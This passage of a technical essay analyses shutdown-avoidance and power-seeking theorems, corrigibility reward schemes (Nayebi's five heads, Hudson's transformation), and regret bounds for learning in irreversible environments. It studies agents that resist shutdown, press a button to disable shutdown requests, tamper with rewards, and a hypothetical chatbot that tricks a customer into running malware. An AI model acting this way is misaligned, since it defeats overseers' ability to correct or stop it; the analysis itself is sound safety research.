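| Everything that affects what happens next | The console's memory | The text, the customer and the computers involved | Yes |
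| The full history | Every screen and action so far | The whole transcript | Yes |
| The network's input | Four merged images | The part of the transcript that fits in the context window | Not in general |

### What counts as the state for a chatbot

The shutdown theorem depends on how many states the analyst counts. One critic had argued that this makes it subjective, since anyone could imagine that a single state is really a million states that look alike. Turner replied in a forum post that he used to believe this but had changed his mind. An engineer who builds an agent decides what it receives as input and what its outputs do. If the next input depends only on the current input and the latest action, these two choices and the behaviour of the world determine the MDP, so the analyst cannot choose the number of states. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really an astronomical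 number of states is therefore a claim about the agent's encoding, which anyone can check, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

Another commenter objected that this only moves the choice to the interface's designer, who could describe Pac-Man with just three states. Turner agreed that there is no single correct interface, but thought one could form expectations about which ones engineers will build. That seems right, but his condition on the next input is strict, and Castro's experiments suggest that single Atari screens don't meet it.

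The critic's main example was a salesperson chatbot. Suppose its state is all the text so far, and it can keep writing after the customer closes the window. Every transcript then has the same number of continuations, and no two conversations lead to the same transcript, so the possible futures form a tree that looks the same from every point. If each transcript gets an independent reward from the same distribution, POWER is equal everywhere. Turner agreed, and concluded that optimal policies in this model have no tendency to seek power, because nothing in the world can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to write. In the earlier example with ten button presses, which has the same structure, half of the records began with shutdown.

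The critic had a different model in mind, in which the state includes the position of every atom and the reward is the money the customer pays. An optimal policy could then include a message that tricks the customer into running malicious software, along with steps to stop anyone from interfering. He also pointed out that adding a log of the agent's actions to any environment turns its possible futures into such a tree, and he found it absurd that a harmless log could remove the reasons for avoiding shutdown.

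Turner answered that the log makes a vast number of new reward functions possible, including one for every sequence of actions. Across all of them, there is no tendency to avoid shutdown, but among those that ignore the log, the tendency is as strong as before. The critic thought that real agents would mostly have simple reward functions, few of which would involve a log. Turner wasn't sure that simplicity has this effect, but he expected instrumental convergence in practice because the goals people give to agents are highly structured.

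For any single reward, such as the customer's money, both models have the same best replies, since the expected payment is a function of the transcript. They differ only in which other reward functions the analyst counts. RLHF resembles the tree in that its reward model scores transcripts. But the reward model is a network that tends to give similar texts similar scores, so rewards that are independent across transcripts describe it badly.

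The tree also loses its symmetry if the chat can end. Suppose the chatbot can either end the conversation now or write ten more replies, with two options for each, and ignore what the customer writes. Once the conversation ends, the transcript never changes. Ending now leads to one final transcript and continuing leads to 1,024, so if their rewards all differ, ending now is average-optimal in only 1 in 1,025 permutations of those rewards. So whether the text-only model shows a tendency to avoid shutdown depends on whether the episode, as the designer defines it, can end.

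### Impossibility and a remedy

The human overseeing an agent may also be unable to see everything the agent sees. In the off-switch game, an agent decides whether to let a human turn it off. *The Oversight Game* summarises the original result, that an agent allows this only if it is uncertain about its own goal and learns something from the human's decision. It also cites Garber and colleagues' finding that private information can lead even an agent that shares the human's goals to resist. In a simplified version, an action is worth 3 in a quarter of cases and −2 in the rest, and only the agent can tell which case it is in. A human who goes by the average always says no, because the average is −0.75. When the action is worth 3, an agent that shares the human's goals therefore does better by acting without asking.

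In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) asks whether any reward can make an agent reliably corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. He uses five criteria from Soares and colleagues (2015). The agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from asking, not seek its own shutdown, create only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its goal.

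Nayebi's impossibility result covers finite POMDPs with three special features. One action turns the agent off, after which it earns 0 forever. Another replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. The POMDPs also contain catastrophic states to which the reward function mistakenly assigns rewards above 0. He proves that no single reward function satisfies all five criteria across this class. An agent that maximises total reward resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it tampers with its rewards whenever it can. At $\gamma=0.9$ and a top reward of 0.7, for example, an agent that tampers and gets 1.5 per step collects 15, while one that doesn't tamper collects at most 7.

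The result depends largely on its assumptions, which make tampering yield more reward than anything else. Partial observation contributes little, because the comparison holds for every belief, including certainty about the state. A gridworld in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) shows the practical difficulty more clearly. An agent heads for a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. The agent makes a detour to press the button if the designer penalises refusing a request, and tries to trigger requests if the designer rewards accepting them.

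Nayebi's remedy is to split the reward into five parts, which he calls heads, and rank them by weight. In his game, the assistant can act, wait for approval, or turn itself off, and it sends the human a message. The heads reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task, in that order.

Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any side effect incurs the full penalty. Switching from acting to waiting raises the first head from −1 to 1, a weighted gain of 14. At worst, the weighted scores of the truthfulness, side-effect and task heads fall by 8, 3 and 2, a total of 13. So an optimal assistant always waits, whatever it has observed. If the penalty for the mildest side effect is only 0.01, the weight on side effects must exceed 200, and the weights above it must grow too.

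The impossibility is avoided because the heads reward asking directly and the proof assumes that rewards stay within a fixed range, which excludes a tampering action with a larger reward than everything else. Having several heads isn't the reason, since the assistant still maximises one weighted sum. The guarantee also covers only asking, not good outcomes. Nayebi gives an example in which a human approves everything and the fully corrigible assistant does harm every time.

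### How errors enter the guarantee

Two errors weaken the single-round guarantee. The model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest gap between the learned weighted reward and the true one, over all histories. The control error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best value. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable side effect is at most

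$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

The margins $\Delta_j$ measure how much the first, third and fourth heads outweigh the ones below them. With the weights above, they are 1, 3 and 1. A good round scores about 11. If both errors are 0.01 on that scale, the bound is 12%.

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem depends on the worst-case error. A head that is wrong by 1 in one history out of 10,000 has a mean-squared error of 0.0001. If it is the first head, the worst-case error is 7 and the bound exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training tends to find such rare histories if they yield high reward.

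Over many rounds, each margin must also outweigh everything that could change later:

$$\Delta_j>\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

The $\alpha$s are the weights and $B$ is the largest task score. With the weights above and $\gamma=0.9$, the right side is 360. Nayebi writes that larger weights can meet the condition for $\gamma$ below 1/3 in the best case, and that clipping the rewards handles higher values of $\gamma$. But by his own definitions, the condition fails unless $\gamma$ is below 1/9, because $\Delta_3$ is always less than $\alpha_4$ and the sum is always more than $4\alpha_4$, since the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. Clipping every round's reward to the same range doesn't solve this. If rewards lie between $-c$ and $c$, a margin can't exceed $2c$, while later rounds could change by $2c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is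 at least $2c$ once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2.

The bound also grows rapidly with the number of rounds, because discounting makes a late failure reduce the return only slightly, so a nearly optimal policy can often fail late. At $\gamma=0.05$, five rounds multiply the error by about 168,000. The current proof covers only agents that give very little weight to rewards beyond the next step. A better proof might show that one unsafe action changes later rewards only slightly.

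Hudson deliberately removes the agent's foresight. In his construction, the state includes the agent's own goal, so changing the goal changes the state, and the agent can refuse changes without penalty. Suppose that, under the original goal, going straight to the target while refusing shutdown is worth 10 and taking the detour to the button is worth 9. Hudson sets $\gamma$ to 0 and rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going straight while accepting now gives a reward slightly above 10 and is the best choice. The agent plans when it predicts those values, so it needs good predictions for situations in which it refuses.

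### What an engineer would have to measure

The July 2025 version of Nayebi's paper calls the framework implementable and proposes a signal for each head in a language model.

| Head | What the theorem rewards | Proposed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval | Probability of the token that ends the output |
| Switch access | Leaving the switch as usable as before | Estimated influence of the model on the switch |
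| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | Accuracy against retrieved documents |
| Low impact | Leaving other goals as achievable as before | Distances between internal representations |
| Task | Doing the job | The usual RLHF reward |

Nayebi's February 2026 version adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. For example, a model can be quick to stop writing and still run commands without asking. For an agent, a log of which commands waited for approval would be a better signal of deference.

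Learning the ranking from human preferences is also difficult. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this is true even when the human is fully rational, because whether the human wants a shutdown depends on the context, and the learned utility follows the majority of cases. Suppose people prefer shutdown in 10% of comparisons, and the reward model's input doesn't include what made those cases different. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns to score staying on 2.2 points higher than shutting down, even in the cases where people wanted a shutdown.

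The control error is probably the hardest quantity to measure, since it requires the optimal value, which researchers can compute for shortened Atari games but not for a language model in use. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the criteria. Over a fixed number of steps, an engineer can estimate the violation rate by sampling episodes. An agent passes the test in his proof if its estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so an agent that violates the criteria in 10% of episodes would usually pass. To have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that happens once in 10,000 episodes, an engineer needs to sample about 30,000 episodes.

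The heads for switch access and low impact both depend on what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing in that round. No log contains this, so the engineer needs a model of how the environment behaves without the assistant.

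## When the agent does not know how the world responds

The shutdown theorem of Turner and colleagues also depends on how the environment responds to the agent. An agent in a new environment has to try its actions to learn what they do, and it can't undo some of them.

### What the agent and the analyst have to know

"Known dynamics" can mean that the agent knows the transition probabilities or that the person applying the theorem does. Turner and colleagues assume only that the agent behaves optimally for these probabilities, not that it is given them. Tabular Q-learning approaches optimal behaviour without storing any transition probabilities. But an agent normally needs long experience of what each action does before it can choose correctly in every state, and the theorem doesn't model that learning period.

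The analyst needs to know the dynamics to check the symmetry that the proof relies on. The paper describes someone who expects to deploy a system in a known environment but isn't sure of its exact reward function. This description fits a game whose code the analyst can read. In a physical environment the analyst has only observations, and no finite number of them can establish an exact symmetry.

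Suppose an agent in the five-state example aims for A from hub 150 times and gets there every time. At 95% confidence, the analyst can rule out only slip rates above about 2%, where a slip takes the agent to the other ending. With a slip rate of 2% and rewards of 0, −1, −100, −10,000 and −1,000,000, off is average-optimal in 80 of the 120 permutations, so the theorem's conclusion is false for that orbit. If the rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is average-optimal falls only from 0.667 to 0.66. An analyst who knows the dynamics only approximately therefore can't guarantee the conclusion for every orbit, but the tendency still holds for typical rewards.

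### Regret and optimism

Ignorance does more harm to the agent. The usual measure of the harm is regret, the reward that a learner loses, compared with an optimal policy, while it is still learning. If $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\Delta(T)=T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

In the earlier bandit problem, the best learner has an expected regret of 0.5 however many tries it gets, because a single mistake reveals the better option. In harder problems regret keeps growing, and theorists look for learners whose regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

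Many algorithms with such guarantees rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty. Suppose action X has succeeded on 60 of 100 tries and action Y on 2 of 4. An agent that always picks the higher average stays with X. If Y's true success rate is 0.8 and X's is 0.6, the agent should expect about 200 fewer successes over the next 1,000 steps than if it switched to Y. An optimistic agent adds a margin for uncertainty to each average. In a simple version, the margin is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. X then scores $0.60+0.10=0.70$ and Y scores $0.50+0.50=1.00$, so the agent tries Y. If Y has succeeded on only 5 of its first 13 tries, its score is $0.38+0.28=0.66$, and the agent goes back to X.

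The agent either gets a high reward because its optimistic estimate is right or soon learns that the estimate is wrong. This argument assumes that the agent can return to X.

### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to MDPs with an algorithm called UCRL2. It keeps the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with its observations so far, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it. It recomputes the policy once it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its regret satisfies

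$$\Delta(T)\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log\frac{T}{\delta}}$$

for every $T$ above 1 and every initial state. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions in each state, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. Apart from the logarithm, a hundred times more steps raise the bound only tenfold, so the guaranteed loss per step falls to a tenth.

$D$ is the diameter. To find it, take a pair of states, choose the policy that gets from one to the other fastest, and note the expected number of steps. The diameter is the largest such number over all pairs:

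$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

The diameter $D$ matters because a learner that tries a bad action may need up to $D$ steps to get back to a good part of the environment.

The five-state example shows how quickly $D$ can grow. Suppose we add an action in A and in B that returns the agent to start, and a technician who restarts the agent from off with probability $p$ at each step. The longest journey is from off to A or B, which takes $1/p+2$ steps on average. The diameter is therefore 3 if $p=1$ and 102 if $p=0.01$. The formula that Jaksch and colleagues derive from their bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence, after about 2.5 billion steps at a diameter of 3 and about 3.8 trillion at 102.

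These are worst-case guarantees, and a sensible learner would solve the example much faster. But some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm and any sufficiently large $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$, there is an MDP in which expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the upper bound is $\sqrt{DS}$ times this lower bound.

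If the technician never comes, the agent can't get from off to any other state, so the diameter is infinite. This holds for any MDP with a terminal state and at least one other state. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown by a terminal state, so the regret bound doesn't cover the environments where their theorem is about avoiding shutdown.

### One irreversible choice

A better algorithm can't remove this restriction. Suppose an agent has two untried actions. One leads to a state that pays 0 at every step forever, the other to a state that pays 1 at every step forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The proof compares two worlds:

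1. In world 1 the left action leads to the bad state, and in world 2 the right action does.
2. Before its first move the agent has no observations, so its probability $p$ of going left is the same in both worlds.
3. After the first move nothing it does makes any difference. Over $T$ steps its expected regret is $pT$ in world 1 and $(1-p)T$ in world 2.
4. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more.

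Flipping a coin achieves exactly $T/2$ in expectation, and a more intelligent agent can do no better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The argument also works if the agent knows where each action leads but not which of the two places gives reward. The optimal policy in the shutdown theorem avoids this difficulty because it is optimal for the true rewards and dynamics.

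The loss depends on how much the two endings differ. In the original five-state example, off gives a reward of 0.6 and A gives 0.7. An agent that knows it should go to A once it reaches hub, but not which action in start leads to hub, has a small worst-case regret of about 0.05 per step that never shrinks.

### How the attitude to untried actions changes the count

How the agent handles its ignorance also affects whether it avoids shutdown. Suppose the agent knows what both actions in start do and that one door in hub leads to A and the other to B, but it has tried neither door and can't come back from either. An optimistic agent treats each door as if it led to the better ending. An agent with an even prior averages the two endings, as the agent facing hidden doors did earlier. A pessimistic agent treats each door as if it led to the worse ending. The table counts permutations for average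 reward.

| Attitude to the untried doors | Original rewards: right / off | Rewards 0 to −1000: right / off | Chance of going right, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the better ending | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 2/3 |
| Averages the endings | 64 / 52, with 4 ties | 40 / 80 | 1/2 |
| Assumes the worse ending | 40 / 80 | 40 / 80 | 1/3 |

The optimistic agent avoids shutdown exactly as often as an agent that knows where the doors lead, although it reaches the worse ending half the time. The pessimistic agent chooses shutdown under most permutations. So knowing only that an agent is still learning isn't enough to tell whether it avoids shutdown under most permutations. Optimism is the standard choice in algorithms with regret guarantees, which favours the theorem's conclusion. But those guarantees rely on the agent being able to try again after a mistake, and theorists tend to recommend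 caution in environments where it can't.

### Resets, priors and restricted environments

Theorists have several ways around the "Heaven or Hell" problem, each of which gives the learner something that the proof withholds.

The most common remedy is to reset the environment. If the agent returns to start after every ten steps, it loses at most 10 from a wrong first choice, however long training lasts, and its expected regret is 5. A simulator can also let the learner query any action in any state and receive a sample of the next state, which is the setting Chi and colleagues analyse. The basic algorithm draws $N$ samples for each state and action, uses the observed frequencies as its estimate of $P$, and solves the resulting MDP by planning. The five-state example has no randomness, so ten queries, one for each action in each state, reveal all its transitions, including that off is permanent,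 without the learner getting stuck there.

This matches simulated training. Engineers restart a game after the player dies, give a language model a fresh copy of each mathematics problem, and rebuild the container in which a coding agent has deleted the wrong files. Optimality for the true dynamics is also easiest to defend in this setting, if the network can reach it. But those dynamics are the simulator's, and a policy that is optimal in the simulator may be wrong about which actions have permanent effects elsewhere.

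Another option is to give the agent a prior, a probability for each possible set of dynamics. The unknown dynamics then become a hidden part of the state, which turns the problem into a POMDP. In the two-action problem, an agent that is 90% sure that left is good goes left and has an expected regret of $0.1T$. No policy does better under that prior, but the regret is still linear in $T$. A prior helps more when the agent can investigate safely. If inspecting the doors takes five steps and reveals which one is good, inspection lowers expected regret whenever $T$ is above 50.

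The remaining option is to exclude bad environments by assumption. MDPs with a finite diameter are called communicating, because the agent can get from every state to every other. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds* covers these, and *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still defines a "no-regret" learner by its performance on communicating MDPs alone. Some results allow weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The five-state example has three separate places where the agent can get stuck, so it fits neither class and is multichain, the most general kind of MDP. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which adds constraints to the reward objective, leaves the multichain case open because a policy used in its proof may not exist there.

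Some papers instead define regret by comparing the learner with a good policy only in the states the learner visits. As Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent that has entered "Hell" then counts as successful, because every action there is equally good. An engineer who reads that an algorithm has sublinear regret should check which definition the paper uses.

Deployment often lacks resets, and an environment in which an agent can send emails or delete the only copy of a file isn't communicating, because the agent can't undo those actions. Of the three assumptions, a prior is the most natural for deployment, but its quality depends on the information behind it. Deployed agents often have options that the proof leaves out, such as asking a person or doing nothing.

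### Asking and abstaining

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. At any step the agent can ask the mentor to show what they would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state. The mentor need not be optimal. In the two-action problem, the agent asks once and follows the mentor's choice.

The agent must eventually stop asking the mentor what to do, which is difficult when there are infinitely many states and the same one may never recur. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor would take in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state, with its safety differing by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has taken that action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one,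 and otherwise asks the mentor. Each wrong prediction it acts on adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of a catastrophe, so $R$ of them add at most $L\varepsilon R$.

That total has to shrink to zero as $T$ grows, because a catastrophe can cost the agent all the reward it would have earned afterwards. A fixed 1% chance of an early catastrophe would already cost up to about $0.01T$. Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to shrink with $T$ quickly enough, and prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

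$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks on about 3% of steps if $n=1$ and on about 53% if $n=10$. They describe the bounds as barely sublinear for large $n$ and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It also needs full observation and a perfect measure of the distance between states.

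Two earlier papers also give regret guarantees for agents with outside help in multichain MDPs with finitely many states. In one, a 2019 paper by Kosoy, the agent has a prior over finitely many hypotheses. According to Plaut and colleagues, it can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the optimal one. This setup is probably the closest match to a deployed agent with a prior and a cautious supervisor, though computing what the agent should believe is infeasible without strong assumptions.

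When nobody is available to ask, the agent may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For each new input, the agent either follows the policy, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit, or abstains, which always gives a reward of 0 and teaches it nothing. Similar inputs have similar rewards, so an input's distance from a familiar one limits how bad the result of following the policy can be.

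Some caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But caution cannot always prevent large regret. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all inputs lie at a distance of 1,000, and the reward can fall by up to 1 per unit of distance. In one world acting always gives a reward of 1, and in the other it always gives −999. An agent that never acts has a regret of 1,000 in the good world, and an agent that acts even once has a regret of at least 999 in the bad one. Any agent's average regret over the two worlds is therefore at least about 500.

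Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it. The algorithm's regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which makes it uninformative for images or text.

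The guarantee depends on the agent knowing that abstaining is worth 0 whatever happens. In the five-state example, the closest equivalent to abstaining is the off state, whose reward comes from the same list as every other state's. An agent that knows its fallback is tolerable has a reason to accept inaction. The permutations in the shutdown theorem remove that knowledge.

### Learning the dynamics without a supervisor

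Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, consider an agent that knows only that the true dynamics belong to some set, and wants the best average reward it can guarantee across that set. They prove that any learner whose regret is sublinear, uniformly across the set, achieves that reward. Such learners exist if every MDP in the set is weakly communicating. Wang and Si also construct a case without this condition in which every policy's regret grows linearly.

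Learners of this kind never stop exploring, so their accumulated shortfall against the guaranteed average can keep growing. Wang and Si's alternative follows the best policy for the worst plausible dynamics and uses a statistical test to check whether the observations fit those dynamics. The agent starts learning only when the test rejects this pessimistic model, which keeps the expected shortfall bounded over any number of steps. The agent explores much less in a world that matches the model.

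Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, work directly with irreversible environments, such as one where a robot can descend a slope too steep to climb again. Their algorithm requires the transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to but not the probabilities. It uses the graph to divide the environment into regions within which the agent can always get back to where it was. It learns the best average reward in each region, then treats the choice among regions as a problem of where to stop.

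In the five-state example, off, A and B are regions with averages of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and start and hub lie outside them. The algorithm has to learn to go right and stop in A. Yu and Heidt prove that its estimates converge to the optimal averages and that, after a finite time, its policies are average-optimal.

This gives a learner the kind of policy that the shutdown theorem assumes, without telling it the transition probabilities in advance. But the proof concerns the final policy, not the agent's losses while learning. A single run may also never visit all the regions, so the data have to come from a simulator or from several runs. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle discover the transition graph by exploring. That is reasonable in a simulator, but in deployment the agent would have to find out which actions are irreversible by taking them.

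## What Puterman, Lattimore and Szepesvári, and other texts supply

Engineers who learn reinforcement learning through PPO meet discounted values early, but seldom encounter average reward, multichain models or optimality as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The shutdown theorem relies on these, and the standard text on them is an operations research book, Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (2005, first published in 1994). Turner and colleagues cite it for the existence of optimal policies and for the long-run shares of time spent in each state that make up their outcomes.

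### Puterman's chapters and the steps of the proof

Chapter 6, on discounted problems, covers what the proof takes for granted before step 1. For a fixed policy $\pi$, Bellman's equation is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. If the matrix $\mathbf{P}_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under that policy, the solution is

$$\mathbf{v}^{\pi}=(\mathbf{I}-\gamma\mathbf{P}_\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

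For the five-state example at $\gamma=0.9$ and the policy that goes right and then to A, the start state's row of the inverse matrix is (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1, 0), the same visit counts we found earlier by following the route. Puterman then proves the facts about Bellman's optimality equation that we used to solve the example. Chapter 5 explains why an agent gains nothing by remembering how it reached a state.

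The material on linear programming in Puterman's chapter 6 makes the appendix of Turner and colleagues' paper much easier to read. The chapter treats the visits as the unknowns, so that the optimal value is the largest available sum of visits times rewards. Turner and colleagues call this dual formulation well known and use it in their first lemma. The same theory explains why they can ignore some outcomes. Suppose the agent could shuttle between A and B, spending half its time in each. Its average reward would be the mean of the two rewards, which never exceeds the larger one, so shuttling can never be the only best choice. Linear programming generalizes this, because a linear score always reaches its maximum at a corner of the region it ranges over. Puterman covers the background on linear programming in Appendix D.

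Step 1 lists long-run time shares, which need some theory of Markov chains. The shuttling agent is in A at one step and in B at the next, so the probability of finding it in A doesn't converge, but the share of time it spends there does. Appendix A handles such cases by averaging over time. Chapter 8 introduces average reward, but much of it concerns models in which every policy ends up in a single recurring set of states, so the average doesn't depend on where the agent starts. An environment where the agent can either shut down for good or stay on for good is never such a model. In the example, the best average is 0.7 from start, hub and A, 0.6 from off and 0.2 from B. A reader who stops after chapter 8 will therefore have learned little about the environments the theorem covers.

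Chapter 9 covers the multichain case, with one equation for the best average $g$ and another for what happens on the way. The first is

$$g(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')$$

In the start state, left leads to a state with a best average of 0.6 and right to one with 0.7, so the agent goes right. The second equation chooses among the actions that keep the best average achievable. Together, the two equations carry out step 3, where the agent picks the best ending and ignores any reward lost on the way.

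Chapter 10 covers the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Every finite MDP has at least one Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. Such a policy is always average-optimal, but the converse is false because average reward ignores temporary differences in reward. The chapter orders the criteria between the two from weakest to strongest, and each one breaks ties that the previous one leaves open.

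The existence proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a rational function of $\gamma$, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. Turner and colleagues also prove this in their appendix and credit the observation to a 1968 paper by Steven Lippman. Two such functions are equal at only finitely many points unless they are equal everywhere, so the best policy can change only finitely often as $\gamma$ rises. But the threshold above which it stops changing depends on the reward function, as the widely spaced rewards showed, so a theorem about average reward doesn't automatically carry over to $\gamma=0.99$.

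### Exercise 1: when does the optimal policy stop changing?

One exercise is to write the values of the two good routes from the start state in terms of $x=1-\gamma$ and find the largest discount factor at which the better route changes, then repeat the calculation with a reward of 0.7 in the off state.

The value of a policy splits into $g/x$, a constant $h$, and terms that vanish as $x$ goes to 0. The constant is the policy's bias, which adds up how far the early rewards lie above or below the long-run average. Going left, the agent receives 0 once instead of 0.6, so the bias is −0.6. On the route to A, it receives 0 and then 0.1 instead of 0.7 each time, so the bias is $-0.7-0.6=-1.3$. The full expressions are

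$$V_{\text{left}}=\frac{0.6}{x}-0.6,\qquad V_{\text{right}}=\frac{0.7}{x}-1.3+0.6\,x$$

and their difference is

$$V_{\text{right}}-V_{\text{left}}=\frac{(1-x)(1-6x)}{10\,x}$$

This is zero only at $x=1$ and $x=1/6$, or $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=5/6$. The choice never changes above $\gamma=5/6$, so going right and then to A is Blackwell optimal.

With a reward of 0.7 in off, both routes have the same average, and their biases are −0.7 and −1.3. Going left is now Blackwell optimal, while the average-reward criterion accepts either route. Because two of the five rewards are equal, the orbit under permutations has 60 members instead of 120. By average reward, going right is strictly better in 34 of them and off in 14, with 12 ties. For any $\gamma$ strictly between 5/6 and 1, off is better in all 12 tied cases, because going right loses reward in hub and leads to an ending that is no better. Avoiding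 shutdown is still optimal in a majority of cases, 34 to 26, but the margin is much smaller than the 34 to 14 under average reward.

### What *Bandit Algorithms* adds

*Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2020) starts from problems with a single state, where the only difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the rewards of its actions. The stochastic part assumes that each action has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. It develops the optimistic method, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average reward, and the inequalities that determine how large the margin must be. A later part on lower bounds shows how well any learner could do. The proof of the shutdown theorem starts after the agent has finished learning and uses none of this, but an engineer needs it to judge whether an agent will get that far.

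The adversarial part drops the fixed reward distributions and lets an opponent choose all the rewards in advance. If a learner has two actions and never randomises, the opponent can work out which one it will pick in each round, set that action's reward to 0 and set the other's to 1. After 10,000 rounds the learner has earned nothing, while one of the two actions, played every time, would have earned at least 5,000. The randomising algorithm Exp3 guarantees an expected regret of at most $2\sqrt{Tk\ln k}$ with $k$ actions over $T$ rounds, or about 235 here. But this regret is measured only against the best single action, a far weaker standard than an optimal policy. The adversarial part is the more relevant one for engineers who keep retraining the reward model while they train the policy.

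The part on contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information before each choice, is the closest to RLHF. Chi and colleagues describe RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole answer as one action, which makes it a single-step MDP. Under that description, the agent has no later state to preserve or lose, so the shutdown theorem does not apply unless the analyst treats each token or command as a separate action.

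The last chapter of Lattimore and Szepesvári moves from bandits to MDPs. It introduces average reward and the diameter, and proves regret bounds like those of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. The closing pages refer readers to work on weakly communicating MDPs and on MDPs whose transition probabilities an adversary chooses. The chapter is a much shorter introduction to average reward than Puterman's, but its guarantees require that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it complements but can't replace his chapter on multichain models.

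An appendix by Turner and colleagues, a good companion to this chapter, redefines POWER for an agent that follows the best policy it knows of, which is close to what Turner had suggested to Ngo. In the paper's example, the agent can reach five endings, but two of them each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With independent uniform rewards, an agent acting at random has a POWER of 1/2. Once the agent has found the three easy endings, its POWER is 3/4, the mean of the largest of three draws, and with full knowledge it is 5/6. The side of the environment that gives an optimal agent more POWER gives this agent less until it finds the two rare actions.

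### Exercise 2: how often must a good learner shut down?

Suppose every episode begins in start and the agent already knows how to reach each ending. Suppose also that each ending's reward is now its probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0: 0.6 for off, 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. We ignore the reward in hub. How often will a good learner choose off in 10,000 episodes?

A classic theorem by Lai and Robbins, which *Bandit Algorithms* covers, gives a minimum for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on all problems of this type. When $T$ is large, the learner must try an inferior option with success rate $\mu$ at least about $\ln T/d(\mu,\mu^*)$ times, where $\mu^*$ is the best success rate and

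$$d(\mu,\mu^*)=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu^*}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu^*}$$

For off, $d(0.6,0.7)=0.0226$ and $\ln 10{,}000=9.21$, so the learner chooses off about $9.21/0.0226\approx 408$ times. For B, $d(0.2,0.7)=0.534$, so about 17 times are enough. These figures are rough because the theorem is exact only in the limit.

The learner has to choose shutdown in about 4% of episodes to establish that shutdown is slightly worse than A. An engineer who counted shutdowns during training would therefore be misled about the final policy. Halving a small gap in value between the two endings roughly quadruples the number of visits needed.

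### What neither book covers

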